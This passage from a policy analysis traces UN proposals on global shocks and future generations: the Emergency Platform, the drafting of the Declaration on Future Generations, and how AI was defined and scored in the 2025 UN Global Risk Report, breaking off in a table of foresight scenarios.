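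The 2023 brief offered less on rehearsal than the 2021 proposal. Hoffman quoted the original paragraph, in which Guterres suggested "regular exercises to test efficacy and identify and fill gaps". The brief includes no exercises. The nearest equivalent is a requirement that the future protocols cover "a range of scenarios", without specifying them.

Guterres could fairly reply that critics were asking a response mechanism to prevent crises. In the same brief he assigned better anticipation to the Futures Lab and the Global Risk Report, and called faster progress on existing agreements the most effective way to reduce the effects of shocks on vulnerable people. Hoffman reported a related criticism, that the platform would manage consequences without addressing causes. That is true, but the platform was meant for response. This defence was weaker for AI, because in 2023 the Global Risk Report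 did not yet exist and there was no international agreement on advanced AI for governments to implement faster.

Some critics went further and rejected the idea of a single platform. According to Hoffman, they argued that an economic crisis, a humanitarian disaster and an emergency requiring military protection need such different responses that no single instrument could be flexible enough. Guterres's answer in the brief was that each platform would adapt to the shock. This seems adequate for deciding whom to invite, which can wait until a crisis starts, but it is weaker for preparation, which has to happen beforehand. Guterres could have proposed both a general trigger and a list of rehearsed scenarios, since the two are compatible.

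Yusuf, Shahrukh and Petersen took a different approach, suggesting that the platform learn from each use through better record-keeping and more detailed data. This would help with crises that recur, but less with a danger whose first serious instance might also be the worst. They listed the "unchecked proliferation" of AI among the world's problems, next to pandemics and climate change, but did not propose that the platform prepare for it. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which works on long-term risks, also followed the series and published *Response to Our Common Agenda Policy Brief 1* (Estier, 2023), on future generations. Malou Estier wrote a companion piece on the platform, *Response to Our Common Agenda Policy Brief 2*.

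### Sovereignty, duplication and whose shocks count

The most hostile published criticism came from Brett Schaefer of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, who called the proposal a "stunning attempted power grab" by the Secretary-General. According to the Stimson Center commentary, he feared that the platform would give authority to international officials, create rules above those of states, and press governments to cooperate through its "decrees".

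Hoffman and Ponzio replied that participation would be voluntary and decisions would not be legally binding. They pointed out that Guterres had asked governments to write respect for sovereignty into the Pact, and that he would consult national authorities before convening a platform. They compared the arrangement with Article 99 of the UN Charter, which lets the Secretary-General bring threats to peace to the Security Council's attention and has not undermined the power of governments.

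Hoffman and Ponzio were right about the law. Nothing in the brief would allow the Secretary-General to order a state to do anything, and each state would keep primary responsibility for helping people on its territory. They dealt less fully with influence. The Secretary-General would decide that an event was a global emergency, choose who attended, and ask participants to account for their promises. A small state that depended on loans from the same institutions might find it hard to stay away. According to Hoffman, some governments in the Global South raised this kind of concern and insisted that the platform respect the Charter's ban on interference in domestic affairs.

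Other critics argued that the proposal gave the Secretary-General no new power, because he could already convene people, and that asking permission might even weaken his position by adding procedures. The 2022 crisis group supports the first point. If these critics were right, Schaefer's alarm was misplaced, and so was some of Guterres's enthusiasm, because the proposal would add only speed, prepared staff and a clearer expectation that agencies would take part.

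Hoffman also recorded the complaint about overlap that delegations had raised in 2022. Guterres promised that the platform would not displace existing mechanisms and wrote that it would be a tool for carrying out decisions by the UN's main organs. Whether it helped an agency in the middle of a crisis or only added meetings would depend on the people involved. The complaint is strongest for health and humanitarian relief, where coordination is well established, and very weak for AI, where there was hardly anything to duplicate.

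Hoffman also expected some members of the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, and China to argue that a crisis would count as global only when rich countries suffered too, so debt and inflation could ruin poorer countries for years without qualifying. Yusuf, Shahrukh and Petersen likewise warned of "Global North biases" in deciding what is a global shock. Some members of the Group of 77, thinking of wars and carbon emissions, wanted those responsible for a shock to pay more towards the response. The same principle would apply to AI developers. Hoffman noted that the accountability of companies taking part in a platform was unclear, since international law binds states and UN bodies more directly.

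### AI in the other briefs

None of the eleven briefs was devoted to AI. Nine were still to come in March 2023, and Kosolapova's list of them includes briefs on a global digital compact and a new agenda for peace, the two areas where Guterres had put AI in 2021.

The brief on the Global Digital Compact, published in May, treated AI as a technology that needed governing. It recommended a high-level advisory body of experts from governments, industry, universities and civil society to review how well AI was being governed. This body could notice and report a growing danger, but it would have no part in managing an emergency.

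In *A New Agenda for Peace*, published in July, Guterres asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026 banning lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war. The brief's first recommended action is to eliminate nuclear weapons, and it asks the states that have them to promise never to use them in the meantime. Guterres could be more precise about autonomous weapons partly because he was asking for less, since governments were still developing many of them, while nine states already relied on nuclear arsenals. Like the limits he had proposed in 2021, the treaty would not cover general-purpose systems.

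## 2023–2024: The Declaration on Future Generations, draft by draft

Guterres launched the United Nations brief *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023) alongside the one on the Emergency Platform. In it, he defined future generations as everyone who will come after the people now alive, so the term does not include today's children.

Guterres kept his 2021 proposals for a Special Envoy, a declaration and better use of foresight, and asked for a permanent forum where governments could discuss how to carry out the declaration. He said he intended to appoint the envoy, but the declaration and the forum were for governments to decide. He had dropped his proposal to convert the Trusteeship Council because it "did not find favour among Member States", and recommended a commission under the General Assembly instead. By his count, at least 394 Assembly resolutions had mentioned future generations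 since 1961, and he warned that without a permanent forum the declaration might add to the rhetoric without changing anything.

In his brief, Guterres named many long-term dangers, including climate change, biodiversity loss, inequality and "inadequate stewardship of emerging technologies". He also listed the poor management of "extinction-level threats and catastrophic risks to humanity", without specifying which threats he meant. He suggested that governments use the declaration to recognise that they lived in an era of existential threats and to commit to humanity's continued existence. He based that commitment on the declaration UNESCO's member states adopted in 1997. AI appears in the brief only in an annex listing agreements that refer to future generations, in the title of a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics.

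### A call for a short list

Two months earlier, in *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations*, Hale, Moorhouse and colleagues (2023) had been much more specific. They wanted governments to concentrate on four subjects: a sustainable planet, emerging technology, existential risk and long-term development. They chose subjects where present decisions will have large and lasting effects and people have some control, and warned drafters against "a long list of parochial interests and pet issues". Guterres cited an August 2022 version of the paper.

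They named advanced AI and synthetic biology as the technologies that most worried specialists, and listed AI systems "not aligned with human values" among possible existential risks. They wanted an international body to gather evidence on such technologies, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. They admitted that warnings about technologies that do not yet exist are necessarily speculative.

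Hale and his co-authors argued that governments should consider even unlikely catastrophes, just as drivers wear seat belts even though a fatal accident on any one journey is improbable. A small annual risk also adds up over several generations. Governments tend to neglect these risks because each country pays the full cost of its own precautions, while most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere or not yet born. According to Hale and his co-authors, the United States spent less than $10 billion a year on preventing pandemics before COVID-19, whose lasting economic cost was projected at more than $50 trillion.

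These numbers, like Guterres's vaccine figures, support spending more on pandemics but do not show how much to spend on AI. Hale and his co-authors, however, were asking governments to name the danger and study it, which would cost very little.

### How governments negotiated the text

Consultations on the declaration had begun in June 2022, according to the United Nations web page *Declaration on Future Generations*. The UN ambassadors of the Netherlands and Fiji led them as co-facilitators, who chair the talks and write the drafts. Jamaica's ambassador later replaced Fiji's. In 2024 the co-facilitators, Yoka Brandt of the Netherlands and Brian Wallace of Jamaica, wrote the first full text, known as the zero draft, from suggestions that governments had sent in February (IISD, 2024). They issued it on 26 March and planned the third reading for June, but the negotiations lasted until September.

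On 13 August Brandt and Wallace (2024) sent governments a third revision under a silence procedure, so the text would stand unless a delegation objected by the afternoon of 16 August. According to Surasky's blog post *Broken Silence* (2024), the objectors included the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia and several members of the Group of 77 and China. They objected to paragraphs on human rights, the family, migration, the climate, nuclear weapons and technology, among other subjects.

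The co-facilitators sent a further revision to the President of the General Assembly on 9 September. According to *Declaration on Future Generations* (Surasky, 2024), one delegation still had concerns by then about the paragraphs on families and on peace, and another about those on historical inequalities and migration. The co-facilitators named neither delegation. Surasky thought consensus was still distant, but governments adopted the declaration on 22 September as an annex to the Pact for the Future. He noted that most of the disputes concerned long-standing divisions between governments and had little to do with people not yet born.

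### The technology paragraphs

Each version has one paragraph on technology among its guiding principles and another among its commitments. None of them mentions AI.

| Text (2024) | Guiding principle | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| **Zero draft, 26 March** | Paragraph 15: "safe, secure and trustworthy" technology is necessary for digital transformation | Paragraph 24: reduce the risks of new technologies "in a constructive and safe manner", through global and regional governance, as outlined in the Pact and the Global Digital Compact |
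| **Revision 1, 31 May** | Paragraph 15: adds "ethical" | Paragraph 24: unchanged |
| **Revision 2, 2 July** | Paragraph 17: unchanged, but ends with the word "PLACEHOLDER" in square brackets | Paragraph 29: unchanged, but ends with the same placeholder |
| **Revision 3, 13 August** | Paragraph 17: "responsible and ethical use" of science and technology, in an "open, fair and inclusive environment"; "safe, secure" and "trustworthy" are gone | Paragraph 30: reduce risks through governance "at all levels"; "in a constructive and safe manner" and the references to the Pact and the Compact are gone |
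| **Adopted text, 22 September** | Principle 6: as in revision 3 | Commitment 9: as in revision 3 |

Brandt and Wallace (2024) did not explain the placeholders in their covering letter for revision 2. On 23 July they told delegations that they would hold back the third revision until they could align it with the other summit texts, particularly the Pact. Governments were still negotiating the Pact and the Global Digital Compact, so the placeholders probably kept room for wording from those texts. Surasky's account supports this reading. He described the commitment as an attempted bridge between the three texts, and wrote that the way the negotiations developed led to the removal of the explicit link.

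The replacement wording suggests what governments disagreed about. It has more on sharing technology and closing the gaps between rich and poor countries, and less on safety. Governance at "the global and regional levels" became governance "at all levels", which a government could satisfy with national rules alone. The promise to transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms" was in every version. Delegations objected to both technology paragraphs in August. Brandt and Wallace did not change either afterwards, and the objections had apparently lapsed by 9 September.

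The change from safe technology to responsible use matters for advanced AI because a system can behave dangerously even when its users have good intentions. Governments could have applied the earlier wording to such a system, since "safe" describes the technology itself, while "responsible use" is mainly about the people who use it. The commitment to "mitigate the associated risks" remained and is broad enough to cover both the technology and its use, but after revision 2 the text contained no explicit promise to make AI systems safe.

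The drafters were writing about technology in general and could leave the details to a separate negotiation on digital subjects, so this was probably not a decision about AI in particular.

### Climate, health, nuclear weapons and risk

Numbers in brackets refer to paragraphs in the drafts, and to numbered principles, commitments and actions in the adopted text.

| Text (2024) | Climate | Health | Nuclear weapons | Risks and shocks |
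|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zero draft** | "Guarantee climate justice" through urgent action (23) | Guarantee "the rights of future generations" to health (27) | Not mentioned | Neglected problems "will compound harm to future generations" (8); prepare for global shocks (31) |
| **Revision 1** | Prioritise urgent action and note the importance of "climate justice" (23) | Adds resilient health systems (27) | Not mentioned | Warning about compound harm gone (8); shocks remain (31) |
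| **Revision 2** | "Climate justice" is important "for some" (28) | Adds medicines and vaccines (33) | Not mentioned | Adds "opportunities" to the risks (10) and "crises" to the shocks (37) |
| **Revision 3** | Adds the causes of climate change (16) and the greater responsibility of some states (29) | Health for "present and future generations" (34) | Seek "a safer world without nuclear weapons" (22) | Adds "challenges" to shocks and crises (38) |
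| **Revised text, 9 September** | Reaffirm "the importance of accelerating action" (29) | Unchanged | Advance "the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons" (22) | Unchanged |
| **Adopted text** | Principle 5 and commitment 8 | Commitment 13 | Not mentioned; settle conflicts peacefully (commitment 1) | Preamble; action 4 |

Across the drafts, governments became less willing to write that future people have rights. Paragraph 13 of the United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* referred to their "rights" to prosper. The *REV1 Declaration on Future Generations* changed this to their "ability" to prosper, and the *REV2 Declaration on Future Generations* changed it to their "opportunity". Guterres had reported in his 2023 brief that courts were increasingly protecting future generations in cases about the environment and nuclear testing, so governments had reason to worry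 that a declaration about rights might give litigants another text to quote.

The climate wording changed in almost every version, and Surasky's comparison shows how reordering phrases changed what governments promised. Until revision 3, they promised to "prioritize" urgent action on climate change. After the changes of 9 September, the verb applied only to "critical environmental challenges", and on climate change governments reaffirmed the importance of acting faster. Developing countries did obtain the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all states must protect the climate but some must do more than others. The adopted text adds that how much each must do depends on their "respective capabilities". Governments worked so hard on this paragraph partly because they already had climate commitments to protect or avoid.

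The reference to nuclear weapons was in the text for less than six weeks. The United Nations' *REV3 Declaration on Future Generations* included it in a new commitment on peace. The co-facilitators strengthened it on 9 September but warned that the continuing talks on the Pact could affect the paragraph. Two weeks later, the reference was gone. Governments most likely wanted to negotiate nuclear weapons once, in the Pact, and not again in an annex. One delegation had maintained its concerns about the paragraph, but the co-facilitators did not name that delegation, so the published record does not show whether it had nuclear weapons.

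No version contains the word "pandemic", although governments were negotiating only a few years after COVID-19 emerged. They promised access to vaccines and health systems that can cope with pressure, which would help in a pandemic as well as in ordinary times. The words "existential", "catastrophic" and "extinction" are also missing from every version.

The less obvious term "future-proof" also disappeared. In his 2023 brief, Guterres wrote that "future-proofing" could mean improving the capacity of institutions to "enhance the long-term survival of humanity", including by addressing extreme risks. The zero draft and revision 1 included a promise to "future-proof" decisions or make them "future-proof". Some delegations did not find the term clear enough, and the co-facilitators explained it on 1 July. They circulated the explanation the next day with revision 2, in which the corresponding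 paragraph refers only to "evidence-based decision-making". Delegations may have objected only to the jargon, and there is no evidence that they had the brief's definition in mind.

### The adopted text and the four questions

Of climate change, AI, pandemics and nuclear war, the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) names only climate change. AI falls under "existing, new and emerging technologies", a phrase that also covers solar panels. Pandemics fall under health and future global shocks, and nuclear war under conflicts that governments should resolve peacefully.

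Governments described the harm very briefly, referring to the "adverse impacts" of climate change and the "associated risks" of technology. The text does not distinguish a technology that might put some people out of work from one that might kill millions.

Governments gave themselves the main responsibility for acting, "at all levels", and the UN is to support states that ask for help. Companies appear among the partners with whom governments will share good practice, but the declaration contains no request to them about technology. This matters more for AI than for the other three dangers, because private companies build the most capable systems. Governments directly encouraged private organisations to help return cultural property to its countries of origin, so they could address private actors when they wanted to.

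The Declaration on Future Generations names no event that would trigger action on any of the dangers. In action 4, governments promised to invest in preparing for "future global shocks, crises and challenges" and to use foresight to avoid them, but did not say how much they would spend or by when.

### Criticism of the text, and the case for breadth

Peace Child International, which works with young people, complained in its *Comments on the Zero Draft of the UN Declaration on Future Generations* that most of the commitments had "little, if anything, to do with the existential threats faced by Future Generations". It pointed out that the UN had made the same promises many times before. It also doubted that reports would achieve much, citing the farmers' saying that weighing a pig does not make it grow.

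Peace Child International wanted governments to abolish war, nuclear weapons and fossil fuels by 2045. Even this critic's list went beyond existential threats to include corruption, people-trafficking and fake news. It did not include AI, which the group mentioned only as a possible way to make new global institutions cheaper to run.

Estier, responding to the 2023 brief, had also wanted governments to protect future people by preventing existential catastrophes as well as global shocks. After the summit, the Club of Rome's *With climate change now at our doors* (2024) listed "misaligned artificial intelligence" with nuclear annihilation, climate change, ecological collapse and pandemics as catastrophes that could ruin future generations' prospects. The Club of Rome, an international group long concerned with the limits of economic growth, called the summit's commitments superficial.

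There were good reasons for a broad declaration. Most future people will be born in countries that are now poor or middle-income, so schools, clinics and peace in those countries will help them as well as people alive today. Governments with urgent problems at home were also more likely to accept a text that recognised those problems. Guterres was right that present and future needs often coincide, but the claim in his brief that there was "no trade-off" between them is too strong as a general claim, because money spent on preparing for a danger that never comes cannot also pay for schools.

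Guterres also wrote that there is much about future people that nobody can presume to know. If their wishes are unknown, one reasonable response is to protect conditions that almost anyone would want, such as health, education and a liveable environment. A text for 193 states also has to include the priorities of many of them, and poorer governments might have seen a declaration devoted to extinction as the concern of a few researchers in rich countries. Hale and his co-authors partly anticipated this objection, since long-term development was one of their four subjects.

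The declaration covers so much that it gives a government little help in choosing between priorities. Surasky observed of revision 3 that its promises would benefit people alive today in much the same way as future generations, so it was hard to see what future generations had gained. Length does not explain the problem, since the adopted declaration has about 2,000 words, not many more than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Hale and his co-authors had held up as a model of brevity.

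The strongest argument for singling out existential risk is that an existential catastrophe cannot be reversed, whereas the next generation can rebuild schools that a government has neglected. Governments could have added one sentence on the continued existence of humanity, as Guterres had suggested, without removing anything else. The arguments for breadth do not explain why they left it out. They may have thought the Pact already covered the subject. As the Club of Rome noted, the Pact includes the sentence "We are confronted by rising catastrophic and existential risks", so governments were willing to use those words in the main document.

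### Reading the declaration with the Global Digital Compact

The Declaration on Future Generations does not mention AI, but the Global Digital Compact, the other annex to the Pact, has a section on it. In *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, a 2025 brief for the Stimson Center, Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo argued for reading the two together. In their view, the declaration supplies a duty to consider people in the distant future, and the compact supplies an objective on governing AI. They argued that both rest on principles such as safety and inclusion, and that governments could join them through foresight.

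They described several methods. Horizon scanning means watching systematically for early signs of technical or regulatory change. In backcasting, planners start with a future they want, such as well-governed AI, and work backwards to the decisions that would lead to it. They can also start with a disaster and look for points where someone could have prevented it.

The paper proposed a Global AI Foresight Network through which governments, companies and researchers would exchange what they learn. The network would complement the scientific panel on AI planned in the Compact. The paper also proposed turning the Trusteeship Council into a forum on matters that affect all countries, including AI.

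The declaration and the Compact are easy to read together in principle. The same governments adopted them on the same day as annexes to one resolution, and the promise to reduce the risks of new technologies clearly covers AI. But three successive drafts explicitly linked the two texts, and governments removed the link in the fourth. They may have thought it unnecessary for two annexes to the same document, or they may not have wanted disputes over one text to affect the other. Either way, the combined reading is a proposal about what governments should do next and weak evidence of what they had agreed.

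The texts also have separate reviews. The United Nations scheduled a high-level review of the Compact, with its own progress report, for the Assembly's eighty-second session, which begins in September 2027. The review of the declaration is planned for the following session. Officials could use the gap to carry findings on AI from the first review to the second, but neither text requires them to.

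The network is the easier of the two proposals to achieve, because people can exchange information without asking governments to change any institution. Governments had already rejected Guterres's version of the Trusteeship Council proposal. Even with both in place, catastrophe might get little attention. Yusuf and colleagues gave algorithmic bias, economic disruption, cybersecurity and the use of AI in weapons as examples of the risks to anticipate. They did not include a system that escapes its developers' control, though foresight specialists could add it to their scenarios.

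### The envoy, the report and the review

The provisions on follow-up changed as much as the wording on the dangers. The zero draft and revision 1 listed options for governments, joined by "and/or": encourage the Secretary-General to appoint the envoy, hold an annual forum or a regular high-level meeting, put future generations on the Assembly's agenda, or ask for an annual report. In revision 2, governments would "request" the envoy, which was stronger than encouraging the appointment. In revision 3 and the adopted text, they only "take note" of the Secretary-General's proposal, a phrase diplomats use when they neither approve nor object.

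Governments also reduced the regular review to a single meeting. They scheduled it for the Assembly's eighty-third session (September 2028 to September 2029) and asked the Secretary-General to report on how governments and the UN had carried out the declaration. They did not create the commission that Guterres had recommended, or any other permanent forum. A review after four years is more than most earlier resolutions on future generations seem to have received, but governments set no targets for measuring progress.

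"Take note" did not prevent Guterres from appointing an envoy, because he had presented the post as his own decision. But it left him without clear political support for a new position, and any permanent staff would have needed money from a budget that the Assembly controls. It is unclear whether he filled the post. Yusuf and colleagues wrote in 2025 about "the UN Envoys for technology and future generations" as if both were in place, but this is weak evidence because their source was a paper about creating a voice for future generations at the UN, not an announcement of an appointment.

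As of late 2026, neither the report nor the review meeting was due. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to write the report and, if there is no envoy by then, decide whether to appoint one.

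## 2024–2025: The first UN Global Risk Report

In the spring of 2024, while diplomats were negotiating the Declaration on Future Generations, UN staff were surveying officials, academics, companies and campaigners in 136 countries about 28 global dangers. No draft of the declaration mentioned AI, but the survey included "Negative Outcomes of AI and Frontier Technologies", which respondents had to rate on the same scales as pandemics, climate change and weapons of mass destruction.

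The United Nations promised in the questionnaire to publish the results before the Summit of the Future in September 2024. The report came out on 3 July 2025, according to *UN Global Risk Report Highlights Pandemic and Biorisk Vulnerabilities*, a statement by The Independent Panel, which works on pandemic preparedness. Governments therefore finished the Pact for the Future without the published results.

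### Who made it

Finland, Germany, Norway, Portugal and Singapore gave Guterres's executive office money for the report, and two universities did much of the technical work. The National University of Singapore's Institute for the Public Understanding of Risk led the survey design and analysed the answers, according to the university's *Global risk vulnerabilities an alarming concern* (2025). University of Denver researchers assessed the candidate risks one at a time and supplied modelling for the scenarios, according to the Pardee Institute's *UN Global Risk Report* page.

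The scenarios came from the UN Futures Lab, which Guterres's office set up in 2023. The United Nations' *UN Futures Lab Network Joint Programme* (2024), a planning and funding document, describes a central team with staff in New York, Geneva, Helsinki and Nairobi. UNOPS, the UN agency that manages projects for others, hosts the team. The lab asked for about $1.9 million for 2025, all to go through UNOPS.

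In 2021 Guterres wanted the lab to report on catastrophic risks, among other tasks. By December 2024 its four goals were to help UN staff use foresight, support decision makers, advocate foresight, and publicise its work. The United Nations listed migration, food security, education, peace and security, water, climate change, urban development and inclusion as examples of the subjects the lab covered, but not AI or pandemics.

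The lab also took over an older network of UN foresight specialists. According to UNSCEB, the board that coordinates the UN's agencies, a committee agreed in March 2023 to gradually turn the network into a "community of practice" led by the lab. By the end of 2024 the community reached around 2,250 people across the UN. All this suggests that the lab works as a training and advisory service. It helped with the Global Risk Report much as it had helped the UN's environment agency with a foresight report in 2024.

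### How the survey worked

UN staff extracted over 100 risks from more than 40 existing risk reports. The Denver researchers defined each risk, reviewed the literature on it, estimated how likely it was to occur by 2050 and considered its possible effects. The UN kept risks that had a "non-negligible probability" and would seriously harm both people and ecosystems. The final 28 are seven political risks, six environmental, six societal, five economic and four technological.

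The United Nations (2024) did not include the Denver likelihood estimates in the report. They would have been a useful check on the opinions that followed, even if some were little better than educated guesses.

The online survey took about 25 minutes. The UN told recipients that it had identified them as people with professional experience in risk, but that they needed no specialised knowledge of any particular risk. Respondents first rated all 28 risks from 1 to 7 for both likelihood and severity, and chose when the harm from each would begin. They also ranked the five risks that most deserved action by multilateral institutions such as the UN. The report explains how analysts scored these rankings but does not give the results.

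Software then assigned each respondent five of the 28 risks at random. Respondents rated how well multilateral institutions could identify each of these risks, reduce its likelihood and mitigate its effects. They also chose which kinds of actor could best deal with it and what stood in the way. With 1,111 respondents, each risk received at most about 200 sets of preparedness ratings, compared with up to 1,111 for likelihood and severity.

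The UN received 1,786 responses and removed 675 of them:

| Reason for removal | Responses |
|---|---|
| No consent to take part | 144 |
| Less than 53 per cent of the questions answered | 511 |
| Second response from the same government | 6 |
| Unclear which group the respondent belonged to | 14 |

Of the 1,111 people who remained, 436 were risk experts and academics, 387 worked for civil society organisations, 106 for companies and 86 for the UN. Another 83 answered officially for member states, and each of their responses counted as much as one academic's. The other 13 fitted none of these groups.

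Europe and Northern America supplied 514 respondents, or 46 per cent. Only 169 came from Central and Southern Asia or from Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, two regions that together hold more than half of the world's people. The description of the method mentions no weighting to correct for this. IPUR, the Singapore institute, later held a webinar that it said would examine whether the report captured the "lived realities" of Southeast Asia and other regions.

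### What people rated when they rated AI

Respondents could hover over each risk's name to read its definition. The definition for AI covers adverse effects on societies and ecosystems, "whether intentional or unintentional", from progress in AI and related technologies. Its four examples are growing inequality, bias, conflicts and misinformation. The list is not exhaustive, so a respondent could also have had in mind a system that escapes its developers' control or helps someone make a pathogen, but nothing in the wording would have suggested either.

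The pandemic definition is much closer to a catastrophe than the AI definition is. It describes a pathogen that spreads around the world among people with little or no immunity and overwhelms health systems with "severe morbidity and high mortality". Someone who gave a new pandemic 6 out of 7 for severity was rating an event with many deaths, while someone who gave AI the same score might have been thinking of either biased hiring software in a hundred countries or a war.

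For weapons of mass destruction, the UN used its disarmament office's definition, which lists atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons and any future weapons of comparable destructive effect. Because the definition doesn't specify an event, people asked when such weapons would harm a large portion of humanity could reasonably have thought of the fear and expense they already cause or of a nuclear war. The climate entry, "Inaction on Climate Change", is defined as a failure to take substantial measures, so anyone dissatisfied with current policies could say that it was already occurring, and 70 per cent of respondents did.

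The survey's breadth makes the AI rating still harder to interpret. Its 28 risks separately include inequality, misinformation, large-scale war, cybersecurity and the concentration of power in technology companies. A respondent who worried mainly about AI-generated propaganda might have scored misinformation high and AI modestly, or both high. Misinformation ranked third in importance and AI seventeenth, but some of the concern about misinformation may have been about AI.

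AI also shares its entry with "frontier technologies", a term the UN did not define, though it elsewhere put quantum computing and advanced energy in the same group. The World Economic Forum's survey lists the two separately. Its respondents ranked adverse outcomes of AI fifth among risks over the next ten years and adverse outcomes of frontier technologies twenty-fifth, as reproduced in MHL News' *Global Risks in 2026* (2026). If the UN's respondents held similar views, AI would have scored higher in an entry of its own.

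Some respondents probably rated the labels without opening the definitions. The questionnaire asked about "Erosion of State Authority", which the definition describes as governments no longer being able to keep order or provide services. The UN renamed this risk "State Sovereignty Erosion" in the report, which could mislead because many readers would take a loss of sovereignty to mean interference from abroad.

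The UN thanked nine of its departments and agencies, along with its regional commissions, for help with the list and the definitions. These included the World Health Organization and the disarmament office, but none focused mainly on digital technology, which may explain why the AI entry is so general. However, the environment agency was also missing, and the environmental entries are reasonably specific.

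### The scores

The importance score is a respondent's likelihood rating multiplied by their severity rating, according to the United Nations' *Risk Explorer*, an interactive guide to the results. It can therefore range from 1 to 49. Preparedness is the average of the three ratings for identifying, reducing and mitigating a risk.

| Risk | Importance (rank of 28) | Identify | Reduce | Mitigate | Preparedness | Global Vulnerability? |
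|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction on climate change | 37.2 (1st) | 5.5 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.8 | No |
| New pandemic | 32.1 (12th) | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | Yes |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 31.1 (16th) | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.2 | No |
| AI and frontier technologies | 31.0 (17th) | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | Yes |

AI scored slightly below the average importance of 31.5 for the 28 risks. It ranked eighth from the bottom for preparedness. Respondents thought institutions were particularly weak at identifying AI risks in time, scoring them 4.2, compared with an average of 4.7 for all risks. Only space-based events, cybersecurity and geoengineering scored lower on that question.

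Guterres wrote in the preface that "we remain dangerously unprepared for the risks that matter most". This may be true, but it is a political judgement that the survey supports only in part. The average score for preparedness was 4.3, a little above the middle of the scale, and respondents gave their best preparedness score to climate inaction, the risk they considered most important.

AI ranked among the ten most important risks in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and in Northern Africa and Western Asia, two regions with fewer than 100 respondents each. It did not make the top ten in Europe and Northern America, which had by far the most respondents. A new pandemic made the top ten in two regions, weapons of mass destruction in one, and climate inaction in all seven.

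In the most quoted finding about AI, 42 per cent of those who gave an answer expected AI and frontier technologies to have a significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity within one to seven years, a higher share than for any other risk. The UN therefore showed AI as the risk "most likely to occur" between 2025 and 2031, and IISD repeated that description in its summary.

The description is misleading because people could choose only one period for each risk, including "currently occurring". Since 84 per cent said that misinformation was already doing harm on this scale, at most 16 per cent could put it in the next period, so it could not lead there. AI led because many people thought its worst effects were close but had not yet arrived. This does not mean they thought AI was more likely than misinformation or climate inaction to harm people by 2031. Its lead was not large either,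 since 41 per cent chose the same period for a new pandemic and 38 per cent for a breakdown in cybersecurity.

Even so, the result is evidence of what people in government, business and universities expected. Respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey ranked AI thirtieth over the next two years and fifth over the next ten, so they also expected the danger to grow over the medium term.

### Why AI made the list and nuclear weapons did not

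The UN identified eleven "Global Vulnerabilities", its term for risks that respondents considered both important and poorly prepared for. Four are environmental (natural resource shortages, natural hazards, biodiversity decline and pollution), three are societal (pandemics, biorisks and mass movement of people), and three are technological (cybersecurity, AI and the concentration of power through technology). The eleventh, misinformation, is outside these groups.

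The list includes AI but not weapons of mass destruction. The weapons scored 0.1 higher than AI for importance, which favoured including them, and 0.1 higher for preparedness, which counted against it. Neither gap means much. If ratings typically varied by about 1.5 points around their average, which would be unremarkable on a seven-point scale, a preparedness score from 200 people would have a sampling error of about 0.1. The respondents were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

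Any cut-off produces close cases, and a risk that just misses one has no great cause for complaint if the rule is clear. The UN, however, published no numerical rule. In the report it shaded an area of a chart "where importance is high, and preparedness is low", and the scores near the edge are hard to reconcile with any consistent boundary:

| Risk | Category | Importance | Preparedness | Global Vulnerability? |
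|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale war | Political | 32.6 | 4.3 | No |
| Biorisks | Societal | 32.3 | 4.3 | Yes |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Political | 31.1 | 4.2 | No |
| AI and frontier technologies | Technological | 31.0 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Proliferation of non-state actors | Societal | 30.8 | 3.9 | No |
| Technology-driven power concentration | Technological | 30.8 | 4.1 | Yes |

If the UN had set a minimum score for importance and a maximum for preparedness, the minimum would have had to be 30.8 or lower to include technology-driven power concentration. The maximum would have had to be 4.6 or higher to include pollution, which scored 36.0 for importance and 4.6 for preparedness. Weapons of mass destruction and large-scale war would have easily met both thresholds.

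A rule that lets more important risks qualify at higher levels of preparedness could separate AI from the weapons. It could not explain the result for non-state actors, the entry for terrorist and criminal groups. Respondents rated non-state actors as important as technology-driven power concentration, to one decimal place, and thought institutions were less prepared for them. Any rule based only on importance and preparedness scores should have included non-state actors before power concentration.

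The most likely explanation is that the UN looked for groups of neighbouring points on the chart. It wrote that each cluster belonged "to a single risk category". AI was close to two other technological risks, cybersecurity and power concentration, so the three made a natural group. Weapons of mass destruction were also close to them on the chart but belonged to the political category, where preparedness for the other risks was mostly higher. This is an inference from the published scores, and the UN may have had another reason. The UN included pollution in the environmental group when it introduced the clusters but left it out when it listed them again before the scenarios.

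The UN's method of averaging also affected the results. Respondents gave institutions 4.8 for identifying the danger of weapons of mass destruction but only 3.8 for mitigating the effects, one of the lowest mitigation scores for any risk. The gap makes sense because inspectors and satellites can detect a weapons programme, but nobody could do much for the survivors of a nuclear war. The UN gave identification, reduction and mitigation equal weight, so the high identification score offset the low mitigation score. If it had averaged only reduction and mitigation, weapons of mass destruction would have scored about 3.95 and AI about 4.05, making the weapons the less prepared-for risk.

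So the survey gives no good reason to think that respondents saw AI as a greater vulnerability than nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, since they rated the two almost equally. The label still had consequences, because the UN offered the list as "important pointers for prioritizing action" and chose the subjects of its scenarios from it.

### The four scenarios

The United Nations' *Foresight Scenario Building Methodology* explains how the Futures Lab built its scenarios. The lab first used four standard patterns to describe how cooperation between governments might develop, from collapse to rapid improvement. It then used the connections that survey respondents had drawn between risks to work out how one might lead to others. After considering unlikely events that might have drastic effects, it translated each scenario into inputs for International Futures, the Denver researchers'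 computer model of 188 countries. A group of experts reviewed the results.

| Scenario | Level of cooperation | What sets it off | Where AI appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | Collapsing | Governments abandon climate commitments and major ice shelves collapse | Countries and companies that can monitor the environment with AI gain an advantage over others |
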